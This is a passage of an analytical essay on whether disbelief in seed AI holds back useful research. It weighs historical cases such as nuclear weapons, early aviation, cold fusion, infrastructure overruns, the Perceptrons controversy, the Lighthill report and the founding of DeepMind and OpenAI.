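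Historians disagree about why Germany's wartime nuclear project didn't produce a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, chief scientist of the American mission that investigated it, blamed scientific blunders and Nazi interference. Thomas Powers argued in 1993 that Heisenberg exaggerated the difficulties to keep a bomb out of Hitler's hands. Paul Lawrence Rose argued in 1998 that Heisenberg sincerely believed throughout the war that a bomb needed tons of uranium-235. Mark Walker, who studied the project's wartime reports, thinks the German army understood the problem fairly well and sensibly declined to pay for a weapon it didn't expect in time.

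The Farm Hall transcripts count against both Powers's and Rose's accounts. If Heisenberg had secretly worked out the right answer, he is unlikely to have given his colleagues a wrong one in private. But Hahn asked him why he used to speak of 50 kilograms and now spoke of two tons, which suggests that Heisenberg hadn't held the larger figure all along. The simplest reading, and the one closest to Walker's view, is that he had never studied the question carefully, because nobody expected to have enough uranium-235 to need the answer.

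Resources alone don't explain Germany's decision either. The historian Michael Neufeld estimated that its rocket program cost about half a billion dollars, a quarter as much as the Manhattan Project, and Germany had a smaller economy than the United States. Germany could afford one huge weapons project, and it chose the one whose engineers promised results. Beliefs about feasibility therefore affected where the money went, as supporters of seed AI would predict.

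But more confidence probably wouldn't have produced a German bomb before the war ended. The United States had more money and faced no air raids, yet it didn't test its first bomb until July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The German physicists still didn't have a self-sustaining reactor at the surrender. By Biggs's test, their pessimism was self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have changed the outcome, which looks doubtful for any date before 1945.

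Britain provides better evidence that belief matters. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only about a pound of uranium-235, roughly a hundredth of the correct amount. Their memorandum led the British government to set up a committee, whose 1941 report helped persuade the Americans to start a full-scale project. An optimistic mistake thus helped start an effort that succeeded. It is hard to tell whether Britain would have moved as quickly if Frisch and Peierls had given the correct figure.

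### Knowing that a bomb worked

After Hiroshima, everyone knew that a bomb was possible. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in 1950 that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. Heisenberg is the clearest example. On 14 August 1945, eight days after his mistaken calculation, he gave the other prisoners a lecture with a roughly correct theory of the bomb. He had read newspaper reports in the meantime, so knowing that the bomb worked may not fully explain his progress. But he had known most of the relevant physics for years, and the news gave him a reason to do the calculation properly.

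Governments also changed their minds. Stalin had run a small bomb program since 1943, and within two weeks of Hiroshima he put it under a special committee with almost unlimited resources. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. It is hard to tell how much knowing that a bomb was possible helped, because Soviet spies had also supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb and the United States had published an official account of its methods.

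The later atomic bomb projects weren't faster than the first. The Americans needed about three years from their full commitment in 1942, the Soviet Union four from August 1945, Britain nearly six from its decision in 1947, and China nearly ten from 1955. The comparison is rough because these countries differed greatly in wealth and access to secrets, but it suggests that proof of feasibility did more to make governments willing to pay than to speed up the work. That proof came from a working bomb, and someone who merely assumes that a seed AI is possible has no comparable evidence to offer a government.

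### When the doubters were right

In March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode, and reported more heat than chemical reactions could produce. Most physicists thought this could not be fusion. Hydrogen nuclei repel each other strongly, and those absorbed in palladium don't get close enough to fuse at a useful rate. Ordinary fusion of heavy hydrogen would also produce about a trillion neutrons a second for every watt of heat, enough to kill anyone who worked beside the apparatus for long.

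Despite the physicists' opinion, laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment within weeks, and most found nothing. The state of Utah provided $5 million for a research institute, which closed in 1991. Google later spent about $10 million on a new investigation, and its researchers reported in 2019 that they had found no evidence of the effect. These losses were modest for a chance at almost unlimited energy, so cold fusion supports the premise that a failed attempt can be cheap. It also weakens the premise that people rarely attempt what experts call impossible.

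In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Newcomb recalled a similar case, in which Congress had recently paid for an expedition to Texas to see whether explosions could bring down rain. He compared the plan to blowing up the water in New York Harbor to raise the tide. The scientists who called the plan absurd were right, but enthusiasts ridiculed them, and more cautious people thought it worth a try even if the chances were small.

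Newcomb's verdicts as a whole give a fairer picture of his judgment than the one about airplanes alone. He was wrong that no flying machine built from known materials could carry a person, and that even a successful one would carry only its owner. He was right that explosives cannot produce rain and that nobody can trisect an angle with ruler and compass. So far he has also been right that no known material could make a balloon that floats because its shell is empty of air.

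### The attempts that nobody remembers

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a strategy only by the cases in which it succeeded. Suppose people attempt 100 feats that experts call impossible, and five attempts succeed. A book about the five successes would make ignoring the experts look like excellent advice, although it failed 95 times out of 100. Something like this happened to Newcomb. By 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* was citing him as a refuted authority, while hardly anyone quoted him on rainmaking.

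The bias also works in the other direction, because some feats that were possible may have found nobody to attempt them.

| What people did | The feat was possible | The feat was impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Tried and succeeded | Famous, like the Wrights' flight | Cannot happen |
| Tried and failed | Remembered mainly if somebody else succeeded, like Langley's crashes | Sometimes notorious, like cold fusion, but usually forgotten |
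| Did not try | Leaves almost no trace, and is the loss that supporters of seed AI worry about | Leaves almost no trace, and saves time and money |

The bottom row matters most for the argument about seed AI but has the fewest records. Anecdotes can't show which of its two cells holds more cases. A fair sample must start from the predictions rather than the outcomes. Researchers could take every feat that experts called impossible in a given set of journals over a given period, and record what each expert meant by "impossible" and the reasons given. They could then find out who attempted each feat, at what cost and with what result, and count the feats that remain undecided. A comparison group of feats that experts considered merely difficult would help show whether calling a feat impossible reduced the number of attempts.

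Even that sample would leave some questions open, because we may not know whether a feat is possible if nobody has tried it. Later technology would help in some cases. If people achieve a feat with tools that already existed when experts called it impossible, disbelief may have caused the delay. Flight partly fits this pattern. Wilbur Wright blamed the long failure on a lack of practice in the air, and earlier inventors could have built gliders to practice in. But a powered airplane also needed a light engine, which they didn't have.

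### The fire alarm essay

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay uses the same stories for a different purpose. He argues that no future event will make everyone agree that human-level AI is close, the way a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave a building. He thinks that people who call an invention "impossible" or "fifty years away" usually mean only that they can't see how to build it, and that they feel the same whether it is two years away or fifty. He also says that the people with the most advanced knowledge determine when an invention arrives, so everyone else is likely to see it coming even later than they do.

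He doesn't claim that success is near whenever someone predicts it is fifty years away. He points out that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. The stories are therefore a reason to be uncertain about dates, but they don't show that a feat is possible or that more people should attempt it.

A commenter on the essay explains why wrong forecasts just before a success are weak evidence of bad judgment. If someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, the correct expectation before every roll, including the last, is that it will take 20 more rolls. If breakthroughs arrive at random like this, even a perfect forecaster will look foolish immediately before each one, and we would expect to find gloomy remarks like Wilbur's.

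But flight was more predictable than the roll of a die. In September 1901, Wilbur could list the parts of the problem, say which were nearly solved and identify the most important one. He underestimated the trouble lift would still give him, but his list was a much better guide to the next two years than his mood in August had been. Yudkowsky's claim that people close to an invention can't tell the signs apart is therefore too strong for this case, though it fits the general public and most scientists well.

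The Wrights are also a poor model for deciding what to fund, because nobody could have picked them out in advance. In 1900, a donor looking to back people who ignored the doubters would have chosen Langley or Bell long before two bicycle makers from Ohio. They all believed flight was possible, but the Wrights stood out more for how they worked. They studied why earlier attempts had failed, tested the hardest part first on cheap gliders, and took their own measurements when the published ones seemed wrong.

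## Whether optimistic assumptions help projects succeed

Supporters of seed AI assume that the loss from a failed attempt is small compared with the gain from a success. Famous inventions can't be used to test this assumption, because hardly anyone kept records of the failures. Dams, railways and roads are better documented, and their planners are known for optimism. The economist Albert Hirschman thought this optimism was useful.

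### Hirschman's Hiding Hand

In *The principle of the hiding hand*, Hirschman (1967) argued that people underrate their own inventiveness, because nobody can count on an idea they haven't had yet. People who saw every difficulty in advance would therefore turn down projects they could have completed. If people also underestimate the difficulties by a similar amount, the two errors cancel out. They start, run into trouble when they have invested too much to quit, and have to find a solution. Hirschman called whatever conceals the difficulties the "Hiding Hand".

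Suppose a project will bring in 120. Solving its problems with known methods would bring the total cost to 150, but the builders will find better methods and finish for 100. A planner who foresees the problems but not the better methods expects to lose 30 and turns the project down. If the planner foresees neither and expects a cost of 90, the project goes ahead and gains 20.

Hirschman's main example was the Karnaphuli paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, which opened in 1953 to make paper from bamboo that grew in nearby hills. In the mill's seventh year, the bamboo variety that supplied about 85% of its raw material flowered, which happens only once every 50 to 70 years, and then died. The dead bamboo fell apart on its way down the river, and new shoots would take years to grow to a usable size. The managers first imported pulp, which was expensive. Then they set up an organization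 to collect bamboo from villages across the province, cut other timber in the hills, and got permission to plant six square miles with fast-growing species as an experiment. Hirschman thought the crisis might leave the mill with a more varied supply than its planners had intended.

The managers were resourceful, but Hirschman wrote before anyone knew how the mill would fare in the long run. Flyvbjerg, in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, reports that it lost money throughout the 1970s, though Bangladesh's war of independence in 1971 may be partly to blame. Hirschman also called the flowering "probably unforeseeable", so a pessimistic planner would have missed it too.

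Hirschman described ignorance as a temporary crutch for planners with little experience of solving problems, and warned that people who need it are more likely to start projects that fail. He thought developed countries needed it less because they had made invention routine, and by that reasoning an AI company should hardly need it.

### Two thousand projects and their forecasts

Hirschman had studied 11 projects, and he admitted privately that he had wanted to emphasize unexpected successes, which is a form of survivorship bias. In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested the idea on 2,062 projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. They divided each project's actual construction cost, adjusted for inflation, by the forecast at the time of the decision to build. They did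 the same for benefits, measured by use, such as traffic or electricity generated, usually in the first year. If Hirschman was right, benefits should typically exceed their forecast by more than costs do.

| Type of project | Actual cost ÷ forecast | Actual benefits ÷ forecast | Share where benefits beat their forecast by more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 18% |
| Railways | 1.40 | 0.66 | 17% |
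| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 25% |
| All eight types | 1.39 | 0.90 | 22% |

The average project cost 39% more than planned and delivered 10% less benefit. Hirschman's account fit 22% of projects, including Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than forecast but carried 90% more traffic. In the other 78%, extra benefits did not outweigh the extra costs. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein called this the "Malevolent Hiding Hand", because optimism had hidden the difficulties and nothing had made up for them. The last column of the table covers only the 327 projects with figures for both costs and benefits.

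The test compares each project with its own forecast, so the 78% can include projects that were worth building. Suppose planners expect a road to cost 100 and bring benefits worth 200, but it costs 130 and brings 190. The road counts against Hirschman even though its benefits exceed its cost by 60. The 22% includes any project that stayed on budget and attracted more traffic than expected, so it doesn't measure how often ingenuity rescued a project. The results do show that planners who underestimate costs usually overestimate benefits as well, so their errors add up instead of canceling out.

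Hirschman also expected planners to learn from these experiences and judge risks better. But among the 1,271 projects with a known cost overrun and opening year, overruns didn't shrink over time.

### Which benefits, and which projects

Hirschman's defenders raised several objections, including Lepenies's (2018) argument that large-sample statistics are the wrong way to judge qualitative work like Hirschman's. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, answered that Hirschman's book says people "typically" behave this way, which is a claim about frequency. That answer is fair, and Hirschman's 11 projects were too few to support the claim.

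Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, objected that Flyvbjerg had ignored benefits over a project's full life, as well as unplanned side effects. A dam can run for decades, so its first year may be a poor guide to its total benefits. Flyvbjerg had already argued in his earlier paper that projects with disappointing first years usually continue to disappoint. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, for example, it had only 45% of the train passengers forecast for its first year. In his 2018 reply, Flyvbjerg cited a review of transport projects that found wider economic benefits, where they exist, typically add 10–20%. Adding 20% would raise average benefits from 0.90 to 1.08 times the forecast, still well below the 1.39 ratio for costs.

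Ika also studied 161 projects financed by the World Bank and found that Hirschman's pattern was about four times as common as its opposite. These data are weak. According to Flyvbjerg, project supervisors picked a project they remembered and rated it on a seven-point scale, and people tend to remember their own work favorably. Ika also counted scores of four to seven as success, so random answers would have produced a success rate of 57%. Flyvbjerg's measurements are much better, but they don't show whether the projects were worth building, which was Ika's question.

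Two newer studies come closer to answering the question. In *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023) estimated the value of 43 dams over 40 years of operation. They measured benefits as the cost of generating the same electricity from fossil fuels.

| | Worth more than it cost | Worth less than it cost |
|---|---|---|
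| Cost no more than 10% over the estimate | 18 dams, gaining $11.2 billion | 2 dams, losing $0.1 billion |
| Cost more than 10% over the estimate | 14 dams, gaining $11.3 billion | 9 dams, losing $2.3 billion |

About three quarters of the dams were worth building, including most of those that overran. Ertan in China and Itumbiara in Brazil went over budget, yet each gained more than the nine losing dams in the bottom row lost in total. But the published figures support Hirschman's explanation in only seven of the 14 cases in which a dam overran and still paid. In the other seven, benefits didn't exceed their forecast by more than costs exceeded theirs, and the dam paid because its planners had left a wide enough margin. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins caution that the World Bank appraises projects more carefully than most funders, so dams elsewhere may do worse.

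Parra López (2026), in *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals*, studied 574 transport projects financed by three development banks. Road projects ran almost two years late on average, and costs rose by about 11%, but traffic was also higher than expected. The World Bank had forecast an average annual return of 35.6% on its road projects and later calculated 37.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 2% of those projects lost money, compared with 8% of the bank's railways, ports and other transport projects. The later calculations may be unreliable because the banks made them themselves, about a year after construction ended, when most of the benefits still lay in the future.

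Parra López attributes the good results to the banks' procedures. Governments propose the projects, the banks judge them separately, and someone has to check the forecasts afterwards. If that is right, these projects did well because someone had an incentive to look for difficulties in advance, which is close to the opposite of the Hiding Hand.

### Why research is a different kind of bet

Hirschman's mechanism depends on planners being "caught", with money and prestige already committed, before the trouble appears. Railway builders, for example, usually carry on whatever they learn along the way, because a half-finished railway is nearly worthless. Hirschman contrasted two colonial projects in East Africa that ran into similar financial difficulties. The government abandoned a scheme to grow groundnuts after a few years, while the managers of the Owen Falls dam in Uganda, who couldn't move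 it, built power lines to reach new customers. He conceded that the dam's survival didn't prove it had been a good investment.

Researchers can often stop a project early, and their results vary far more than a builder's. A railway might carry twice as many passengers as expected, but not a thousand times as many, whereas a successful line of research can be worth hundreds of times what it cost.

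Suppose 100 construction projects, each with a budget of $10 million and forecast benefits of $14 million, miss their forecasts by the average amounts that Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found. Suppose also that 99 of 100 research attempts, at $10 million each, fail and the other produces something worth $1 billion, and that a $1 million trial is enough to show that 90 of the attempts are hopeless. The research figures are invented.

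| 100 attempts | Spent | Gained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction projects | $1,390 million | $1,260 million | Loss of $130 million |
| Research, every attempt completed | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | Break even |
| Research, 90 attempts stopped after the trial | $190 million | $1,000 million | Gain of $810 million |

The construction projects lose money, even though nearly all of them produce something useful. The research fails 99% of the time but still makes a large profit, all of which comes from stopping early. Optimism may help get the attempts started, but a team that hides its difficulties from itself or its funders will keep going after it should have stopped.

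Hirschman pointed out the opposite danger, that people may give up on a project that one more effort would have saved. In the example, even if the trial wrongly rejected half of the attempts that would have succeeded, the average gain would fall to $500 million, still $310 million more than the cost. Luck matters more, because if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, there is a 37% chance that all 100 fail.

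### When the comparison fails for a costly AI project

Early work on seed AI was cheap. Lenat could find out what was wrong with Eurisko using some computer time and several years of his own work. An attempt that needs a leading AI company's resources may be more like building a dam, where failure is expensive.

The savings in the example depend on a cheap and informative trial. If researchers could recognize a hopeless design only after spending $9 million of the $10 million, the total bill would be $910 million and the profit would fall to $90 million. AI researchers can predict some properties of large models from small ones, but they don't know whether self-improvement is one of them. A small system may stall only because it is too small, as when the Self-Taught Optimizer's loop failed with GPT-3.5 and worked with GPT-4.

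A funder also has to be able to afford many attempts. If each full attempt costs $10 billion, a funder making 100 attempts would spend $190 billion even if it stopped 90 of them at the trial stage. A company that can pay for only five, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 95% chance of getting nothing. Even if the average return is as good as before, the company could go bankrupt before any attempt succeeds.

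Similar attempts tend to fail together. If 100 teams train similar models in similar ways, and the shared method has a flaw that prevents sustained self-improvement, the later attempts add almost nothing to the chance of success. A funder who noticed the pattern could stop after the first few failures, but teams that start at the same time, or keep their failures secret, can't learn from each other.

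People often continue projects even when they could stop. Flyvbjerg cites an estimate that organizations abandon only about 9% of IT projects, although IT projects are among the easiest to abandon and among the worst performers. A company that has promised investors a self-improving AI, built data centers for it and hired thousands of people is "caught" in the sense Hirschman described. Unlike the owner of a failed dam, it can use its chips for other work or sell them, so failure would cost it less than it spent.

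The example also assumes that a failure costs no more than its budget. That is usually true of a failed experiment, but it may not be for an AI that gets better at changing itself but doesn't do what its builders intended. If one of the 99 failures caused $1 billion of damage, the gain of $810 million would become a loss of $190 million.

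## How belief and disbelief moved effort in AI research

The argument that calling seed AI impossible does harm assumes that people rarely attempt what they think can't be done. AI's history is a good test of this assumption because experts wrote off several lines of research that later succeeded, and some of the people who gave them up have explained why. The main difficulty is isolating the effect of disbelief, which usually came together with slow computers and failed experiments, either of which can drive researchers out of a field on its own.

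### What *Perceptrons* proved

Neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, are the best-known case. In 1958, the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned from examples to sort patterns. Each of its detectors responded to a few points of an image. An output unit multiplied each detector's signal by an adjustable weight, added up the results and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights could perform a task, his training method would find one in a finite number of steps.

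For some tasks, no such weights exist. One such task requires a unit with two inputs, weights a and b, and threshold t to fire when exactly one input is on.

1. With both inputs off, the total is 0, so t must be at least 0 to keep the unit from firing.
2. With one input on, the total is a or b, so both must be greater than t.
3. With both inputs on, the total is a + b. This is more than 2t, and therefore more than t, so the unit fires when it shouldn't.

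One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the total. With a and b at 1 and t at 0.5, the output is right in all four cases. But Rosenblatt's method could train only one layer of weights, and in the 1960s nobody had a reliable way to train several.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT extended this kind of reasoning to whole images in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). One of their results concerns whether a perceptron can tell if a figure is connected. A figure in two pieces can be drawn so that changing either its left end or its right end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves them separate. If each detector covers only a small area, no detector covers both ends, so each change adds the same amount to the total whether or not the other is made. Each change alone must add enough to make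 the output unit fire. Both together add even more, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure with both changes as connected.

These proofs are correct, but they apply to perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for networks with more layers, and they called checking this judgement an important research problem. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) found that many people nevertheless took the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless. Papert later complained that AI researchers had used it that way. He described the standard history as a romantic, fairytale-like story in which he had a part, in *One AI or Many?* on The Daily Papert.

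### The researchers who had already left

Two of the three main American groups had left the field before the book came out, so the simplest version of that story, in which the book killed the field, is incomplete. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University tried for years to train networks with several layers and never succeeded. By about 1966, the group had turned to antennas that learn to ignore interference, which used the same mathematics and worked. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran short of money and ideas at about the same time. It hired one of Minsky's former students to teach it the programming language Lisp, and later built a mobile robot called Shakey.

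These researchers hadn't decided that neural networks were impossible. Nils Nilsson, a leading member of the Shakey group, still expected the networks to be useful some day but thought his team had taken them as far as it could. Minsky's criticism may have had some influence before 1969, because he had published parts of it in 1961 and had been a consultant to the group. But the researchers could have learned about the problems from Rosenblatt himself, who had published a list of fifteen in 1962, including the lack of an efficient way to train more layers.

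Rosenblatt never gave up. Until shortly before he died in 1971, he was working on a perceptron called Tobermory that was supposed to see, hear and speak. He still believed in the approach but lacked money. The Office of Naval Research, his main supporter, typically gave grants of $40,000 to $50,000. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could spend millions, but it favored symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the naval office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book appeared. A colleague at Cornell University blamed a later loss of funds on the Mansfield Amendment, which tied military research money to military needs.

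More money might not have helped. Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's funding, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Yovits was defending his own agency's choices, but Widrow's failure supports his view, because Widrow lacked a method rather than a machine.

In a later article, Olazaran argues that the debate came to be read as a final defeat for neural networks because symbolic AI was rising, gaining money and authority. This explains well why people read so much into the book, but it explains the decline of neural network research less well. Olazaran's approach treats the winning side's technical superiority as a result of a controversy, never as its cause, so it can't measure how much the technical failures mattered. His interviews are better evidence on that point, and they suggest that most of the researchers left because they were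 stuck.

Disbelief did more damage afterwards. The main AI textbooks of the 1980s contained little about neural networks. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, Patrick Winston never mentioned them in his, and Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences of hers because no attempt had succeeded. Yet in his 1974 doctoral thesis, Paul Werbos had already described a way to train them by working backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Hardly anyone took up the method, now called backpropagation, until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986.

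The early demonstrations used tiny networks, so slow computers probably don't explain those twelve years, though they do explain much of the wait that followed. Neural networks didn't take over image recognition until about 2012, when researchers had cheap graphics chips and millions of labeled pictures. Disbelief may therefore have delayed the key method by a decade, but the practical results by much less.

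It also didn't stop everybody. Hinton began his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh in 1972 under Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had lost faith in neural networks and urged him to change subject, but Hinton carried on. A doctoral student needs little funding, so he can ignore the general opinion more easily than Rosenblatt could, who wanted to build large machines.

### The Lighthill report

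In 1971, Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. He was new to the field and spent about two months on the review. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from other scientists. Lighthill approved of automation for specific purposes and of computer models of the brain. He was much harsher about the work meant to link the two, which he called "Building Robots" and which included general problem-solving.

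Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten choices at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans. A computer a thousand times as fast can look only three steps further ahead. Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when people gave them a great deal of knowledge about a narrow subject. This was a good description of the programs he reviewed, and faster computers alone would not have solved their problems.

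Some of his other judgments were too broad. He wrote that handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach", but by the 1990s neural networks were reading handwritten checks for banks. He was more careful about computers that could teach in ordinary language. He said only that the 1970s were the wrong decade to start on them, and he was right.

A retrospective overview in a later online copy of the Lighthill report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among Britain's academic establishment, which lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major British program came only after a meeting in September 1982. The funder's doubts came before the report, so this is a less clear case of disbelief cutting off research than it looks. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered the supposedly independent report before Lighthill wrote it. The Royal Society's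 *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's worries about cost. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh goes further and writes that the report's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. John McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* describes the purpose more neutrally, as helping the council decide on grant requests.

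According to Agar, Lighthill also believed throughout his career that the best science stayed close to practical problems. Someone with that view might have cut the same projects even if he had expected them to succeed in fifty years.

Outside Britain, the field kept growing. Membership of the main American association for AI researchers, a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241. By mid-1978, during what people often call the first "AI winter", it had reached 3,500. Membership doesn't measure funding, and Haigh accepts in Communications of the ACM that the most prominent laboratories may have suffered. But much of the pressure on them came from Congress, which in 1973 barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military use. Congress was concerned about the military's power over universities during the Vietnam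 War, and its decision had little to do with whether AI was possible.

### Why automatic programming faded

A program that writes programs is closer to a seed AI than a perceptron is. Automatic programming was a strong subfield for AI's first 25 years, but Hall wrote in 2007 that it then "languished and has largely disappeared". Supporters of seed AI could see this decline as the kind of loss they warn about, since writing better code is the obvious way for a program to extend its own abilities.

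Hall's explanation, which he credits to the computer scientist Lou Steinberg, is technical. Automatic programming saves effort only if describing what a program should do is much simpler than writing it. But a short description leaves things out. Someone who asks for a program that books meetings doesn't explain that people sleep at night or that two meetings can't use the same room at once. Filling such gaps may require knowledge of almost anything about the world, which no machine of the 1980s had.

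Stalled progress and more rewarding work elsewhere were enough to make researchers leave automatic programming, even if none of them believed it was impossible. The problem was later solved by language models, which learn about the world from enormous amounts of text as well as code. Most of the research that made these models possible was about translation and predicting text. A larger and more confident group of researchers working on automatic programming in 1990 would still have lacked the text, the chips and the training methods, so disbelief probably did not hold the field back much.

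### When promises drive money away

Some social scientists study the influence of forecasts, in a field called the sociology of expectations. In the 1990s, Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how a promise can turn into an obligation. Once enough people accept that a technology has a future, funders set up programs for it, researchers present their work as part of that future, and companies join because they fear being left behind. Their example was membrane technology, which separates substances with thin filters. Scattered lines of work became a recognized field partly because people had started to talk about them as one.

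This supports the claim that belief moves effort, but also explains how belief can backfire. In a 2006 review, Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente noted that promoters of a technology tend to raise expectations early to win support, and that the later disappointment can damage a whole field's credibility. They also noted that people close to the research often see more uncertainty than people further away, who hear mainly the promise. Most of this work is case studies of technologies that attracted attention, so it offers little evidence about ideas that nobody promoted.

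AI depended on promises more than most fields did. Haigh argues in *Communications of the ACM* that it needed expensive computers, produced little that companies wanted to buy, and relied on a few wealthy sponsors who had to believe that spectacular success was close. The perceptron shown at a Navy press event in 1958 could tell whether a square was on the left or the right. *The New York Times* reported afterward that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In 1960, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon declared that machines would be able to replace people in every role in an organization in much less than 25 years.

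Rosenblatt complained about the press coverage, and his critics held the publicity against him for years. In his report, Lighthill also cited inflated claims. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He answered that it would be wise to check how earlier predictions had turned out. Some of the disbelief that supporters of seed AI complain about was thus a reaction to others' overconfidence.

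The boom of the 1980s is the clearest example. Its main product was the expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to work out how to assemble orders, and said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Japan started a large national project, and American researchers used the fear of Japanese competition to get money from their own government. In 1983, the Pentagon began a program whose promised results included a self-driving vehicle.

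A year later, at the field's main American conference, Drew McDermott of Yale University warned that excessive expectations would "eventually result in disaster". He described a worst case in which the military program collapsed, companies lost interest and researchers renamed their projects to avoid being associated with AI. Much of this happened. The Pentagon dropped its vehicle project at the end of 1987, and many of the new companies failed. By 2010, according to Communications of the ACM, references to AI in English books had fallen to less than a third of their peak.

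Expert systems were also expensive to maintain, so disappointed expectations weren't the only cause. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, also began as a bold idea that many people doubted, and start-ups promoted them in the same years. They became a lasting industry because they kept working after customers bought them. Large promises seem to do lasting harm mainly when the results don't arrive, and nobody could promise with much confidence that work on a seed AI would produce results.

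The collapse had some benefits. *Between the Booms*, in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that the loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas. Disbelief in those approaches shifted effort to other methods, including neural networks, which later succeeded. Researchers had continued to work on neural networks under names like "machine learning" and "pattern recognition".

### People who assumed success

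The premise also implies that people who believe a seed AI can be built will try to build one, and some did. Douglas Lenat, the creator of Eurisko, started a project called Cyc in the 1980s to give a computer everyday knowledge. He estimated that entering knowledge by hand would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading and invent new rules of thumb. An industrial consortium supported Cyc for about a decade. Cyc grew to 30 million rules but never became able to learn the rest on its own.

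Yudkowsky and his backers founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to build a seed AI. Yudkowsky set a target date of 2010 but preferred 2005. He wrote that these were deadlines, not the most likely dates. He expected to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people. He thought an organization of that size could probably succeed if it had unlimited time.

The Institute didn't build a seed AI by either date. Its failure is a poor test of whether anyone could, because the Institute was tiny and had turned to the dangers of AI by the middle of the decade. The failure is better evidence that confidence doesn't make up for the lack of a workable method, since the founder believed in the goal as firmly as anyone and planned his life around it.

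Yudkowsky's plan also described the wrong route. He thought that a seed AI would need a huge amount of brilliant, original programming. He rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough, which he said earlier AI researchers had usually believed. The systems that now come closest to a seed AI owe much more to fairly simple training methods, vast amounts of text and many chips than to hand-written designs for a mind. He was ahead of his time in proposing that AI should first justify its cost by helping programmers in the background, finding bugs and making software cheaper. Coding did become one of the main commercial uses of language models, though it took more than twenty years and a different kind of AI.

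DeepMind and OpenAI are better evidence for the value of belief. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, an aim many academics then considered eccentric. Peter Thiel became an early investor after Hassabis and Legg approached him at a conference run by the Singularity Institute. Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI followed in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, and acknowledged in its announcement that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, the Institute's message had more effect than its attempt to write a program.

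Yet the ideas those companies built on came largely from people with narrower goals. Hinton and his students improved image and speech recognition. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, as a better way to translate. None of them had to assume that general AI was near. Belief in general AI mattered more later, when it made OpenAI willing to spend heavily on larger and larger language models before anyone knew how useful they would be.

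Judging that belief by DeepMind and OpenAI alone would be survivorship bias. Vicarious, founded in California in 2010, also aimed at human-level AI and had money from Thiel's investment fund. It tried to copy how the brain's cortex handles vision. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it in 2022 for its robotics work, at a small fraction of what DeepMind had become worth. The founders of DeepMind and Vicarious both believed in the goal, so belief can't explain why only DeepMind became a leader.

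### What researchers and investors believe now

AI researchers are split on self-improvement. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023. Some respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, progress will become more than ten times as fast within five years. About half of those who answered thought the argument had at least a roughly even chance of being right.

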